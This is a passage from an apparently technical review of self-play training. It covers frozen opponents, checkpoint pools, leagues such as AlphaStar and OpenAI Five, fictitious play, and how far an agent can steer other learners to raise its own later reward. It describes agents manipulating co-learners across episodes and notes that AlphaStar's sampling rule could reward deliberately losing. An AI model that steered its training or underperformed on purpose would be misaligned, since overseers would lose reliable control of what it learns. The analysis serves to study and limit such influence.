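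This arrangement isolates the opponent more than freezing its weights does. The opponent's moves are recorded before the updates, so a change in the model's play can't affect even the opponent's next move until new matches begin. The reward depends mostly on predicting the recorded move and choosing the right reply, not on the total score of a match.

Xie and colleagues tested the model against an algorithm that estimates how its opponent learns. Midway through one run, at update 125, the model lost by an average of 1.55 points per match. It finished the run with an average gain of 0.75, but the uncertainty intervals for both roles included zero. Its results also rose and fell in a second run, which sampled fewer answers for each decision. Xie and colleagues conclude that neither run shows a reliable benefit from more updates. When the final model played itself, the seeker won by 17 points,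 up from 6.8 at the start. Equilibrium play would bring this margin to zero, so the two roles had not improved together.

In another run, the model was trained for 300 updates on matches against one frozen copy that was never refreshed. It then gained about 27 points per match against a simple rule that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, roughly broke even against the more adaptive algorithm, and lost by 10 to 12 points against GPT-5.4. These results fit with the model learning to beat predictable play, but they don't isolate the effect of refreshing the opponent, because the two procedures also differed in their data, number of updates and reward weighting.

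### What freezing gives in return

Developers accept these drawbacks because a live opponent makes learning harder. *SPIRAL* notes that when an opponent's strategy changes, the learner's environment changes too, and the estimates that guide each update become noisier. If the agent's average reward falls against a frozen opponent, the cause must be its own changes or chance. Against a live opponent, reward can also fall because the opponent has improved, even if the agent plays as well as before, which makes it harder to tell which of the agent's choices deserve credit.

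*SPIRAL* needed a separate correction to train a single model in both roles. It keeps a running average reward for each role in each game and compares each result with that average. Without the correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35 to 12 per cent. This test shows that self-play can fail badly, but it doesn't show that freezing the opponent would have prevented the failure, because the correction deals with differences between the roles. A fixed opponent doesn't guarantee stable training either, as *SPIRAL*'s random player and Yang and colleagues' untrained generator show.

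Freezing can also save time. Co-training took Liu and colleagues 44 to 48 per cent longer than training the defender alone, because the model had to write new attacks during training. A frozen generator also lets developers check and filter a whole set of examples before another model learns from them, as Yang and colleagues did.

Frozen opponents are most clearly useful for evaluation. A win rate near one half against a recent copy doesn't show whether an agent has improved. Orsula's self-play agent, for example, had an almost flat reward curve for most of its training while its play kept improving. A frozen opponent lets developers compare versions months apart and other researchers repeat the test. The test opponent should stay out of training, because an agent that has practised against it can score well without playing well in general.

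### How often should the opponent change?

Frequent refreshes keep the opponent close to the agent's level and give the agent less time to overfit to one snapshot. They also give the agent more chances to influence its future opponent. Infrequent refreshes have the opposite effects and risk the stalls described above.

No study seems to measure both sides of this trade-off. The experiments above don't establish the effect on training quality, because Yang and colleagues gave the detector more training with every round, and Xie and colleagues changed several settings between their refreshed and unrefreshed runs. Neither group measured influence between the learners. A direct test would pair a shaping agent with a naive learner, vary only the refresh interval, and measure both how much the shaper gains by steering the learner and how well each agent plays against new opponents.

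Until someone runs such a test, we can estimate from the training setup how often A's influence on B could affect A's reward. It can do so only if the period that the reward covers extends past a refresh of B. Suppose the reward covers five consecutive episodes, as in the language-model shaping experiment, starting at any episode. If the developer refreshes B after every 100 of A's episodes, only the 4 per cent of periods that start in the last four episodes before a refresh extend past it. The share rises to 40 per cent with a refresh every ten episodes and 100 per cent with a refresh every episode. If the reward covers only one episode, the share is zero at any refresh interval, and if it covers the whole run, the period includes every refresh.

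Slow refreshes therefore protect best against agents whose rewards cover only a short period. They protect less against a process that rewards results over the whole run. Longer phases for B can also increase the effect of each refresh, as in the Up/Down game.

The two agents' phases can differ in length. A developer who worries only about A steering B could give A long phases, so that A's reward seldom extends past a refresh, and B short phases, so that B changes less in response to A. A would then have more time to overfit to each snapshot, and B would have less time to improve. This schedule would also make it easier for B to steer A, because B's short phases would let its reward extend past refreshes more often and A's long phases would give A time to respond fully.

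## Do pools of past checkpoints cut the influence or delay it?

When developers refresh a frozen opponent, they can keep the old snapshot and go on using it. A stored set of past snapshots is a checkpoint pool. Training with one usually works like this:

1. At fixed intervals, save a copy of the current policy and add it to the pool.
2. At the start of each episode, sample one opponent from the pool and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
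3. Use the games to update only the current agent, never the snapshots.

Rho and colleagues trained their boxing, fencing and air hockey robots this way. With K snapshots in the pool, they drew the newest with probability p and each older one with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). A higher p makes the opponents more recent but less varied. They list p as 0.6 in most games and 0.3 in boxing. They split 4,096 simultaneous matches into at most ten groups, each with one shared opponent, because a separate policy for every match would have taken too much memory.

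If the sampling probabilities are fixed, a pool of past checkpoints blocks influence between refreshes as completely as a single frozen opponent does. The two start to differ after the next snapshot enters the pool.

### One learner or several

When a single learner trains against a pool of its own past checkpoints, its present behaviour shapes the opponents its later versions will face. If today's policy always opens with the same attack, later versions that play its snapshot will be rewarded for defending against that attack. Present behaviour therefore affects later reward, though this is not strictly the cross-episode channel because no other learner is involved. An agent rewarded over the whole run could gain by leaving weak snapshots for its later versions to beat.

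A league is a pool that several learners share. Here A can influence B even if neither ever meets a live opponent:

1. A finishes a phase of training, and the developer adds its snapshot A₁ to the pool.
2. B meets A₁ in some of its games and updates on the results. At the end of this phase, B's snapshot B₂ enters the pool.
3. A meets B₂ in some of its games, and its reward depends on what B learned from A₁.

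The shortest round trip therefore takes two refreshes. If A₁ makes up a share s of B's opponents and B₂ a share r of A's, then for a small update by B, the round trip's influence is roughly s · r times what it would be if each learner trained only against the other's newest snapshot. With ten snapshots on each side and uniform sampling, that factor is one hundredth. But A₁ stays in the pool and affects B again in the next phase, and B's later snapshots inherit what B has already learned.

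*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such arrangements with a matrix that records how often each policy trains against each other policy. In traditional self-play, the entries for later opponents are all zero, because a policy can train only against policies that already exist. A₁ therefore never meets an opponent that has learned from it, but the learner that produced A₁ does, because it goes on to produce A₂ and A₃. To find out whether influence can return to a learner, a developer has to trace which learners train on which other learners' snapshots. If A trains on B's snapshots but B trains only on its own, A's behaviour can't affect B and so can't influence A through B.

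As in alternating training, A's reward favours using this round trip only if it extends over several phases.

### How a pool spreads influence over time

The effect of uniform sampling on timing follows from simple arithmetic, although none of the works discussed here reports these totals. Suppose the developer adds one snapshot at the start of each phase, so that the pool holds ten in phase 10 and 100 in phase 100. Snapshot 10 then supplies 1/10 of the opponents in phase 10, 1/11 in phase 11 and 1/100 in phase 100. Its total over phases 10 to 100 is

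1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/100 ≈ 2.4

or about 2.4 phases' worth of games. If the agent trained only against the newest snapshot, snapshot 10 would supply every opponent in phase 10 and none afterwards, for a total of exactly one phase. Uniform sampling thus makes this snapshot's influence weaker at any moment but larger in total. It reaches one full phase's worth of games only in phase 26.

Snapshot 10 gains at the expense of later ones. Over 100 phases, 100 snapshots share 100 phases' worth of games, so each supplies one phase's worth on average, however they are sampled. Under uniform sampling, snapshot 1 supplies 5.2 phases' worth, snapshot 50 supplies 0.7 and snapshot 90 only 0.1. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found the same skew when it plotted how often two training runs drew each stored policy. It warns that the learner may spend too much time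 against early opponents that play almost at random, and proposes a rule, δ-Limit Uniform, that gives later policies more weight. The skew also means that an agent's behaviour has the longest direct effect on later training early in a run, when the agent is probably least able to steer anyone deliberately.

Other sampling rules fall between these extremes. One that Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, δ-uniform sampling, draws evenly from only the most recent part of the pool. The same arithmetic gives these figures for snapshot 10:

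| Sampling rule | Share of games in phase 10 | Share in phase 100 | Total, in phases' worth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Newest with probability 0.6, the rest uniform | 60% | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| Uniform over the most recent half | 17% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Uniform over the whole pool | 10% | 1% | 2.4 |

If the pool keeps only the most recent half of the snapshots, snapshot 10 has no direct effect after phase 20. Its indirect effect can last longer, because the policies that trained against it are still in the pool and the current agent descends from them.

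Like slow refreshes, this delay protects mainly against agents whose rewards cover a short period. If an agent's reward covers phases 10 and 11, that period includes every game in which snapshot 10 appears under the newest-only rule, but only about 8 per cent of such games up to phase 100 under uniform sampling.

### When dilution stops the influence

These totals measure exposure, meaning how often a learner meets a snapshot. A learner's response need not be proportional to exposure, as the earlier Up/Down game shows. In that game, A earns 2 from playing Up against Left and 4 from playing Up against Right, but B learns to play Right only from opponents that play Down. The slope of B's reward as it moves towards Right is the share of its opponents that play Down minus the share that play Up.

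Suppose all ten of A's stored snapshots play Up and all ten of B's play Left. A then finishes a phase on Down, so its eleventh snapshot plays Down. What B does next depends on how it samples:

| How B samples A's snapshots | Share playing Down | Slope towards Right | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 100% | +1.0 | Moves to Right |
| Newest with probability 0.6 | 60% | +0.2 | Moves to Right five times more slowly |
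| Newest with probability 0.3 | 30% | −0.4 | Stays on Left |
| Uniform | 9% | −0.8 | Stays on Left |

A single Down snapshot has no effect on B under uniform sampling, but with p at 0.6 it makes B switch to Right if the phase is long enough. If A samples B's snapshots by the same rule, A then meets Right in 60 per cent of its games and earns 3.2 per episode from Up. This is less than the 4 it would earn if it met only B's newest snapshot, but still well above the 2 it would earn against Left.

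A persistent agent can still influence B under the uniform pool. If A finishes every phase on Down, the Down snapshots outnumber the Up ones after eleven phases, and B starts to move towards Right. By then B has saved twenty Left snapshots, so its first Right snapshot makes up only one in 21 of A's opponents and raises A's reward for playing Up to about 2.1. After twenty Right snapshots, that reward reaches 3. As before, A gives up a reward of only 1 per phase by leaving a Down snapshot.

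In this game, the uniform pool blocks an occasional attempt at influence and delays a sustained one by many phases. The threshold is sharp because B has already settled firmly on Left. An undecided learner would shift a little in response to even a rare opponent.

### OpenAI Five

Large game-playing systems combined pools with many games between current policies. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The latest policy played itself in 80 per cent of training games and a past version in the other 20 per cent. Berner and colleagues included past versions to prevent strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to handle a wide range of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

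They gave each past version i a quality score q_i and drew it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Every ten iterations, they added the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell:

q_i ← q_i − η/(N · p_i)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. The score did not change when the past version won. Dividing by p_i corrects for the agent meeting some versions more often than others. If the agent beats version i in a share w_i of their games, version i's score falls by an expected η · w_i/N per game against the pool, however often version i appears. The agent therefore plays the versions it reliably beats less and less, and training concentrates on those that still beat it.

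Under this rule, a snapshot's influence lasts longer the longer it stays difficult to beat. Berner and colleagues found that older versions soon dropped out when the agent improved quickly. Later in training, when progress was slower, the agent played against many more of its past versions. A snapshot's influence therefore takes longest to fade when learning slows down.

In the 80 per cent of games between current policies, the parameters on both sides changed many times before a game ended. A game could take up to two hours to run, and waiting for it to finish made the training data too old to be useful, so the system sent off data after every 34 seconds of play and fetched new parameters about once a minute. Play early in a game could therefore in principle alter the opponent that the agent faced later in the same game. Even a reward that stops at the end of the episode would cover some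 of that effect.

There are two reasons to expect a weak effect. Each 34-second stretch was only about 1/11,500 of the largest training batches, although Meulemans and colleagues showed that many small effects can add up when the same policy plays every game. The same network also played both sides of a zero-sum game. Berner and colleagues report no test for such steering. Still, the example shows that an episode-length reward excludes influence through updates only if the updates wait until the episode ends.

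### AlphaStar

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which was trained in a league with twelve learners. StarCraft II is a strategy game with three playable races, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were meant to beat everyone. Main exploiters were trained to exploit weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters to exploit weaknesses in the whole league. Over 44 days, the learners added almost 900 frozen players to the pool.

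A main agent played 35 per cent of its training games in self-play against the latest main agents, 50 per cent against past players from the whole league, and 15 per cent against past main exploiters and older main agents that it could no longer beat. If there were no suitable opponents for that last 15 per cent, those games also went to self-play, which raised its share to 50 per cent.

Vinyals and colleagues chose the frozen opponents according to the agent's win rate, a method they call prioritised fictitious self-play. Agent A meets frozen player B, from a set of candidates C, with probability

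P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

The function f turns a win rate x into a weight. The default was f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^c, which favours opponents that A tends to lose to. A larger exponent c favours them more strongly. Because f_hard(1) is zero, A plays no games against an opponent it always beats. The alternative, f_var(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near A's own level, and Vinyals and colleagues used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. With three candidates, the formulas give these shares:

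| A's win rate against the candidate | f_hard with c = 1 | f_hard with c = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

Under uniform sampling, a pool of 900 would dilute a new snapshot to about one in 900 of A's opponents. Under f_hard, a snapshot that beats A can make up many times that share, and it keeps its share until A learns to beat it. A's results also affect which opponents it meets next, so it may have a reason to lose on purpose.

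AlphaStar's league is designed so that the main agents' behaviour affects their own later training through exploiters. A main exploiter trains against the current main agents, or against their past versions when the current ones are too hard, and learns from whatever weaknesses they show. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or after four billion steps of training. The main agents then train against that copy. DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

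The influence that returns to the main agent can be strong. If a new exploiter has beaten A in more than 70 per cent of games, its weight under f_hard with c = 1 is above 0.7. An opponent that A beats 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.1, so A meets the exploiter at least seven times as often as that opponent. The wait of four billion steps is also short compared with the whole run. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so it took roughly 22 hours.

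After a frozen copy of a main exploiter enters the league, the live exploiter goes back to the parameters it had after imitating human games. This erases what the live exploiter learned from the main agents, but the frozen copy keeps it. Resetting a learner therefore doesn't remove an earlier influence if the learner's snapshots stay in other learners' pools.

The main agents could also influence one another directly, because Vinyals and colleagues' self-play matched the latest agents for all three races. Some of a main agent's opponents were therefore separate networks that were still learning. If A and B each play 35 per cent of their games against the other's current policy, then for a small update A's influence is about 12 per cent (0.35 × 0.35) of what it would be if they trained only against each other. This is an upper limit, because the basic 35 per cent self-play share also has to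 cover other opponents. If self-play rises to 50 per cent, the limit is 25 per cent. This influence can return after the next update, even if no new snapshot has entered the league.

Some implementations reduce live play when the opponents are poorly matched. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, third-party code for a similar league, first picks a current main agent for self-play. If that agent is too strong for the learner, the code substitutes one of the agent's past versions. The share of live play set in the training recipe is therefore an upper limit.

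The three systems differ widely in how much live play they kept:

| System | Games against a current policy | Games against frozen snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Rho and colleagues' robots, after any warm-up | None | All |
| OpenAI Five | 80% | 20% |
| AlphaStar's main agents | 35 to 50% | 50 to 65% |

Even the robots first trained against the current policy in air hockey and boxing, for 2,000 of 70,000 updates. OpenAI Five's pool could isolate the agent from a changing opponent in at most a fifth of its games. AlphaStar's pool could do so in up to two thirds, but its exploiters adapted to a main agent's play and the agent then faced frozen copies of them, so its play still affected its later opponents. Vinyals and colleagues kept the live games because agents learn quickly through self-play. Neither they nor Berner and colleagues measured whether any agent learned to steer its future opponents.

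## Can a learner that responds to average past play be steered?

Sampling opponents evenly from every past checkpoint comes close to an older idea in game theory. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player treats the opponent as if it drew its moves from a fixed distribution. The player estimates that distribution from past frequencies and plays the best response to the estimate. If the opponent has played action a in n(a) of the first t rounds, the player's belief that a comes next is

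belief(a) = n(a) / t

In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) express the same rule in terms of payoffs. The player picks the action that would have earned the most in total against all the opponent's past moves. The player updates after every round, so a round counts as an episode here.

Averaging can affect influence in two ways, depending on whose play is averaged. If A faces the average of B's past play, A's opponent changes slowly, so any effect A has on B shows up in that opponent late and in weakened form. If B learns from the average of A's past play, A can still teach B, but A's new play has to outweigh everything B has already seen.

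### From counts to neural networks

Counting moves is practical only in small games. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe how Brown's rule grew into a method for large ones. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and colleagues introduced in 2015, finds the best response by reinforcement learning and learns the average policy from records of the agent's own play. The neural version of 2016 gives each agent two networks, each with its own memory:

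- The best-response network learns by reinforcement learning how much each action is likely to earn. Its memory holds the agent's most recent steps of play, 200,000 of them in experiments on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards.
- The average-policy network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. Its memory holds up to two million examples of them. A method called reservoir sampling gives every example, old or new, the same chance of being in that memory.

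At the start of each episode, the agent plays its best-response network with probability η and its average-policy network otherwise. If η were zero, the agent would generate no new best-response behaviour for the average-policy network to imitate. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1 in Leduc poker. If two agents choose independently, both play their average policies in 81 per cent of episodes (0.9 × 0.9), and at least one plays its current best response in the other 19 per cent. Each agent faces the other's current best response in 10 per cent of episodes.

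Neural fictitious self-play doesn't completely replace the learning opponent with a fixed one. Suppose A's best-response network changes. B plays against the changed network in 10 per cent of its games, and A plays against B's altered best response in 10 per cent of its own. For small updates, the influence through this fast route is about 1 per cent of what it would be if both agents always played their best-response networks. A also influences B more slowly, because B's altered best responses enter the memory that trains its average-policy network, which A meets in the other 90 per cent of games. That network keeps learning too, so neither agent faces a frozen opponent even in the 81 per cent of episodes where both play their average policies.

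The dilution also depends on both agents following the algorithm. B's best-response network learns from a window of recent games, which reflect A's average past play only because A plays its own average-policy network most of the time. If a developer replaced A with a different kind of agent, such as one trained to shape its opponent, B would respond to whatever that agent had done recently. After 200,000 of B's steps, no earlier games would remain in its memory.

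Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the plain average with a computed mixture. The method keeps a pool of policies for each player and a table of how they score against one another. It uses the table to compute a mixture of each player's policies, often an equilibrium, then trains a new best response to the opponent's mixture and adds it to the pool. If the mixture weights all policies equally, the method is close to fictitious play.

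With an equilibrium mixture, a policy's weight depends on what it earns for its owner, not on how often it appears. This can block teaching that would work under a plain average. In the Up/Down game, A could steer B under uniform sampling by saving enough snapshots that play Down. But A earns 1 less from Down than from Up against every policy of B's, so an equilibrium of the table gives Down no weight, however many copies A saves, and B never trains against it. This blocks only policies that lower their owner's payoff in the table. A new policy that scores well can take most of the weight at once, giving it far more influence than it would have as one more entry in a long average.

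### The price of changing an average

Suppose a learner has watched t rounds and believes that its opponent plays some action with probability b. After one more round, the belief becomes (t·b + x)/(t + 1), where x is 1 if the opponent played that action and 0 if not. The belief changes by (x − b)/(t + 1), which is at most about 1/t in size, so a single round can change it less as the history grows.

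A stag hunt shows what a teacher gives up to steer such a learner. Each player chooses Stag or Hare. If both choose Stag, each earns 4. Hare always earns 3, and a player who chooses Stag alone earns 0. A learner that believes the other player will choose Stag with probability p expects to earn 4p from Stag, so it is willing to switch from Hare only when p is at least three quarters.

Suppose the learner has seen 100 rounds of Hare, and the teacher begins to play Stag. After n rounds of Stag, the learner's belief is n/(100 + n), which reaches three quarters at n = 300. The teacher earns 0 in those rounds when Hare would have earned 3, so it gives up 900. Once both play Stag, it earns 4 a round, only 1 more than before, and needs another 900 rounds to recover the loss. A learner that responds only to the last round is far cheaper to teach:

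| What the learner remembers | Rounds of Stag needed | Teacher's loss | Further rounds to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last round only | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 rounds of Hare | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 rounds of Hare | 300 | 900 | 900 |
| 1,000 rounds of Hare | 3,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Averaging doesn't prevent teaching in this game, but the number of rounds needed to switch the learner grows in proportion to the length of the history, so only a patient teacher will try. Suppose the teacher values each round's reward 1 per cent less than the previous round's. Switching the learner after n rounds is then worthwhile only if 4 × 0.99ⁿ is at least 3, which allows n up to 28. This teacher would teach a learner that had seen nine rounds of Hare but not one that had seen ten. For 100 rounds of Hare, the discount would have to be less than about 0.1 per cent a round.

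Being taught benefits the learner in the stag hunt, where its reward rises from 3 to 4, but it can hurt the learner in other games. In the earlier example from Schipper, the row player earned 13 by playing honestly and 15 by repeating a second action that lowered her reward at first. Schipper doesn't tie the example to a particular learning rule, but we can work it out for fictitious play. After 100 honest rounds, she has to play the second action about 100 times before the learner changes its reply. She earns 9 instead of 13 in each of those rounds, so she loses 400 in total. She then gains 2 a round and recovers the loss in 200 rounds. She can recover it in 160 by alternating between the two actions while keeping the second just ahead in the count, which earns her 15.5 on average. The learner's reward falls from 13 to 7 if she only repeats the second action, and to 9.5 if she alternates.

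### What Schipper's theorem covers

Schipper's theorem about teaching learners that ignore the other player's payoffs has two further conditions. The players must see each other's past actions, and the learner's rule must reach equilibrium in every finite game that has an equilibrium without randomising. Schipper also shows that there is no such rule that both players would want to keep, and that this result still holds when players discount future payoffs, if they are patient enough.

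Fictitious play ignores the other player's payoffs, but Heinrich and Silver note that its averages converge only in certain classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, so the general theorem doesn't cover it. More specific support comes from a 1993 example, which Schipper credits to Fudenberg and Kreps, of a player who gains a leader's advantage over a fictitious player.

A teacher also has to know which replies it can induce. Schipper shows that a teacher can work this out from the learner's behaviour if the learner's rule depends on a fixed number of recent rounds and doesn't change over time. The teacher pretends to have one set of payoffs after another, sees where play settles each time, and then picks the pretence that gives it the highest payoff. This method requires a learner that forgets earlier trials, but a learner using fictitious play responds to the average of all past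 rounds.

Schipper proves that in games where one outcome is best for both players, some learning rule always reaches that outcome, leaving a teacher nothing to gain. The stag hunt is such a game, but a fictitious player with a history of 100 rounds of Hare keeps playing Hare, so a patient teacher still gains by moving it to Stag.

People do teach this way. In one of the laboratory studies Schipper cites, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) found that players may give up immediate payoff to change what an opponent does later.

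### When a small change in belief changes everything

The stag-hunt learner is slow to switch replies because its belief starts far from the point at which its best reply changes. A learner whose belief is near that point can switch quickly, even after a long history.

Suppose a learner in matching pennies wins when the coins match, has seen 50 heads and 50 tails, and breaks ties in favour of heads. It plays heads, and the opponent wins with tails. Tails now leads by 51 to 50, so the learner plays tails, and the opponent wins with heads. The counts are level again and the cycle repeats. The learner's belief never moves by more than about one hundredth, but it switches its reply and loses every round. Such near-ties arise in ordinary fictitious play, because when two fictitious players meet in matching pennies, their averages converge to an even mix, where each is indifferent between its two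 replies.

The usual measure of this failure is regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines it as the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opponent moves. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as play goes on, whatever the opponent does. In the example, always playing heads would have earned the learner about 0, while fictitious play loses a point every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues point out that fictitious play is not guaranteed to be no-regret.

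A smoother rule does much better here. Multiplicative weights gives each action a probability proportional to e^(s·G), where G is the action's total past payoff and s is a step size. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and m actions for the learner, two bounds from Assos and colleagues together limit what an opponent can win in a zero-sum game, beyond the value of the game, to

log(m)/s + s·T/2

over T rounds. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and s at 0.01, that comes to about 119 points. Against fictitious play, the opponent in the example wins 10,000.

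Playing an average policy also provides protection that learning from an average does not. A neural fictitious self-play agent plays its average policy in 90 per cent of episodes, and no opponent can beat an even mix of heads and tails. While the average stays near even, an opponent that could perfectly predict the agent's best response would gain only in the other 10 per cent of episodes, or about 0.1 points per episode overall.

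### How a long memory can cost the learner

No-regret learning limits steering in zero-sum games, but not in general. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much a player who knows the game (the "optimizer") can earn against a no-regret learner over T rounds. Let V be the optimizer's Stackelberg payoff per round, meaning what it would earn as the leader.

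If the learner has no weakly dominated action (one that some alternative always at least equals), the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to V per round in the long run. It repeats the Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the intended reply. Any other reply then gives the learner a lower payoff, and a no-regret learner can make such mistakes only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

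Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer cannot do better than V per round, in the long run, under any one of three conditions:

- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, as in a zero-sum game.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has no swap regret, meaning that it couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

Outside these cases, the optimizer can sometimes earn much more than V. The learners at risk are mean-based, which means that they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well behind the leader's. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so is fictitious play. This is the game Deng and colleagues use, with 0.01 in place of a payoff that they let shrink as T grows. The optimizer's payoff comes first:

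| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the optimizer −2. The optimizer's Stackelberg payoff is 0.

Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner's choice depends on how much each action would have earned in total so far:

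| Point in the game | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 rounds of Top | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| After 5 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| After 250 rounds of Bottom | −245 | −250 | 0 |
| After 500 rounds of Bottom | −495 | 0 | 0 |

A fictitious player stays on Left through the first half, and the optimizer loses nothing. A few rounds into the second half, the player switches to Right and stays there almost to the end. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but the losses it would have made in the first half lower its average payoff throughout the 500 rounds of the second. The optimizer collects 2 a round for about 495 rounds, so it averages 0.99 over the whole game instead of 0.

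A learner that responded only to the last round would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Middle. It would never play Right, so the optimizer could never earn more than 0 a round after the first. In the stag hunt, the optimizer had to give up more to teach a learner with a long memory. In this game, a long memory delays the learner's response when the optimizer changes its play, and the optimizer earns its whole profit during that delay.

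The learner's ordinary regret is close to zero, because no single action would have earned it more than about 0 over the 1,000 rounds. Its swap regret is large, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it almost 500 more. A developer who wants to limit steering in games like this should therefore look for a learner with low swap regret rather than a longer average. Even against such a learner, the optimizer still gets its Stackelberg payoff, which can be well above its equilibrium payoff. In the Up/Down game, the Stackelberg payoff is 3.5 a round and the equilibrium payoff is 2.

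### How hard is it to find a good plan?

Deng and colleagues showed that steering a mean-based learner amounts to planning a path through the learner's possible states. Each state is a list of the total payoffs for the learner's actions, and each of the optimizer's moves shifts the state in a known direction. They left open how to find the best path.

Assos and colleagues later proved that planning against fictitious play is hard in general. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the best total payoff in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, the number of rounds and the precision required. Their proof relies on the difficulty of distinguishing a best total of T from one of T − 1, so it left open whether an optimizer could efficiently get close enough for practical purposes.

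Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, close much of that gap. They report that Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman showed in 2025 that even coming within a fixed loss per round is hard against multiplicative weights. Their own theorem extends this result to every deterministic mean-based learner that tracks the leading action closely enough, even if the optimizer may randomise in every round. Fictitious play meets this condition because it gives no probability to an action that has fallen behind.

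These results offer a developer little protection. They cover the worst case in games whose size grows with the number of rounds, and they rule out only plans guaranteed to be nearly optimal. A plan that is far from optimal can still benefit the player who uses it. The plan that beat the three-action learner has only two steps, and the stag-hunt teacher just plays Stag.

A teacher that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may need many rounds to find the Stackelberg strategy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) that in some games, finding it by interaction takes exponentially many rounds against mean-based no-regret learners, but only polynomially many against learners with no swap regret. They also cite a 2025 result by Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang that the number of rounds needed against fictitious play can grow exponentially with the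 precision required. Each experiment is slow because the teacher has to shift the learner's whole history before it can see a new reply. A teacher can thus win more against a learner that responds to a long average than against one with low swap regret, but the Stackelberg strategy can be harder to find.

An agent in an ordinary training run is usually like this uninformed teacher. It learns by trial and error, and in the stag hunt it would lose 300 rounds before seeing any sign that Stag was working. If training counts only the reward from the current round, it would push the agent back to Hare long before then. An agent that already knew the learner's rule and payoffs, perhaps from earlier training, could skip the search, and the length of the average would then affect only how much reward it gave up while steering the learner.

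## How well do checkpoint pools and averaged opponents train agents?

Developers usually adopt checkpoint pools and averaged opponents because an agent that trains only against its current self can go round in circles.

An agent that trains only against its latest snapshot can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the agent trains until it finds the best response to the snapshot, and the developer then refreshes the snapshot. If the first snapshot plays rock, the agent learns paper, then scissors, then rock, so the snapshot plays rock again after the third refresh. The training results look excellent because every version beats its predecessor in every game, but every version also loses to the one from two refreshes earlier.

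Smaller steps don't reliably solve the problem. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities a little at a time, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically under plain self-play. Some value-based methods, which estimate what each action is worth and pick the best, cannot represent a random mix of moves.

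In a richer game, an agent can escape the circle by learning a counter to every attack and using whichever one fits. But it can also forget a counter. If its opponents stop attacking by air, it earns no reward for keeping its air defence, and later updates may overwrite that skill. An opponent that rediscovers the air attack will then win. Training against past snapshots keeps rewarding the agent for beating old attacks. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that meets all three moves equally often gains nothing by switching to any of them.

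### What fictitious play guarantees

Facing fictitious play's average of earlier versions is the same as facing one of them, drawn at random before the game and kept until the end, as in uniform sampling from a complete checkpoint pool. Rudolph and colleagues measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium by its exploitability:

exploitability = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

J is the first player's expected reward. The maximum is over every policy π₁′ for the first player, and the minimum is over every policy π₂′ for the second. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is what a perfect opponent would win per game if it played each side half the time.

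In such games, the exploitability of fictitious play's average approaches zero as the number of versions grows. Heinrich and Silver also list potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing strategy. These include games in which all players share one reward. The guarantee doesn't cover zero-sum games with three or more players, because any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no choices but absorbs the others' gains and losses.

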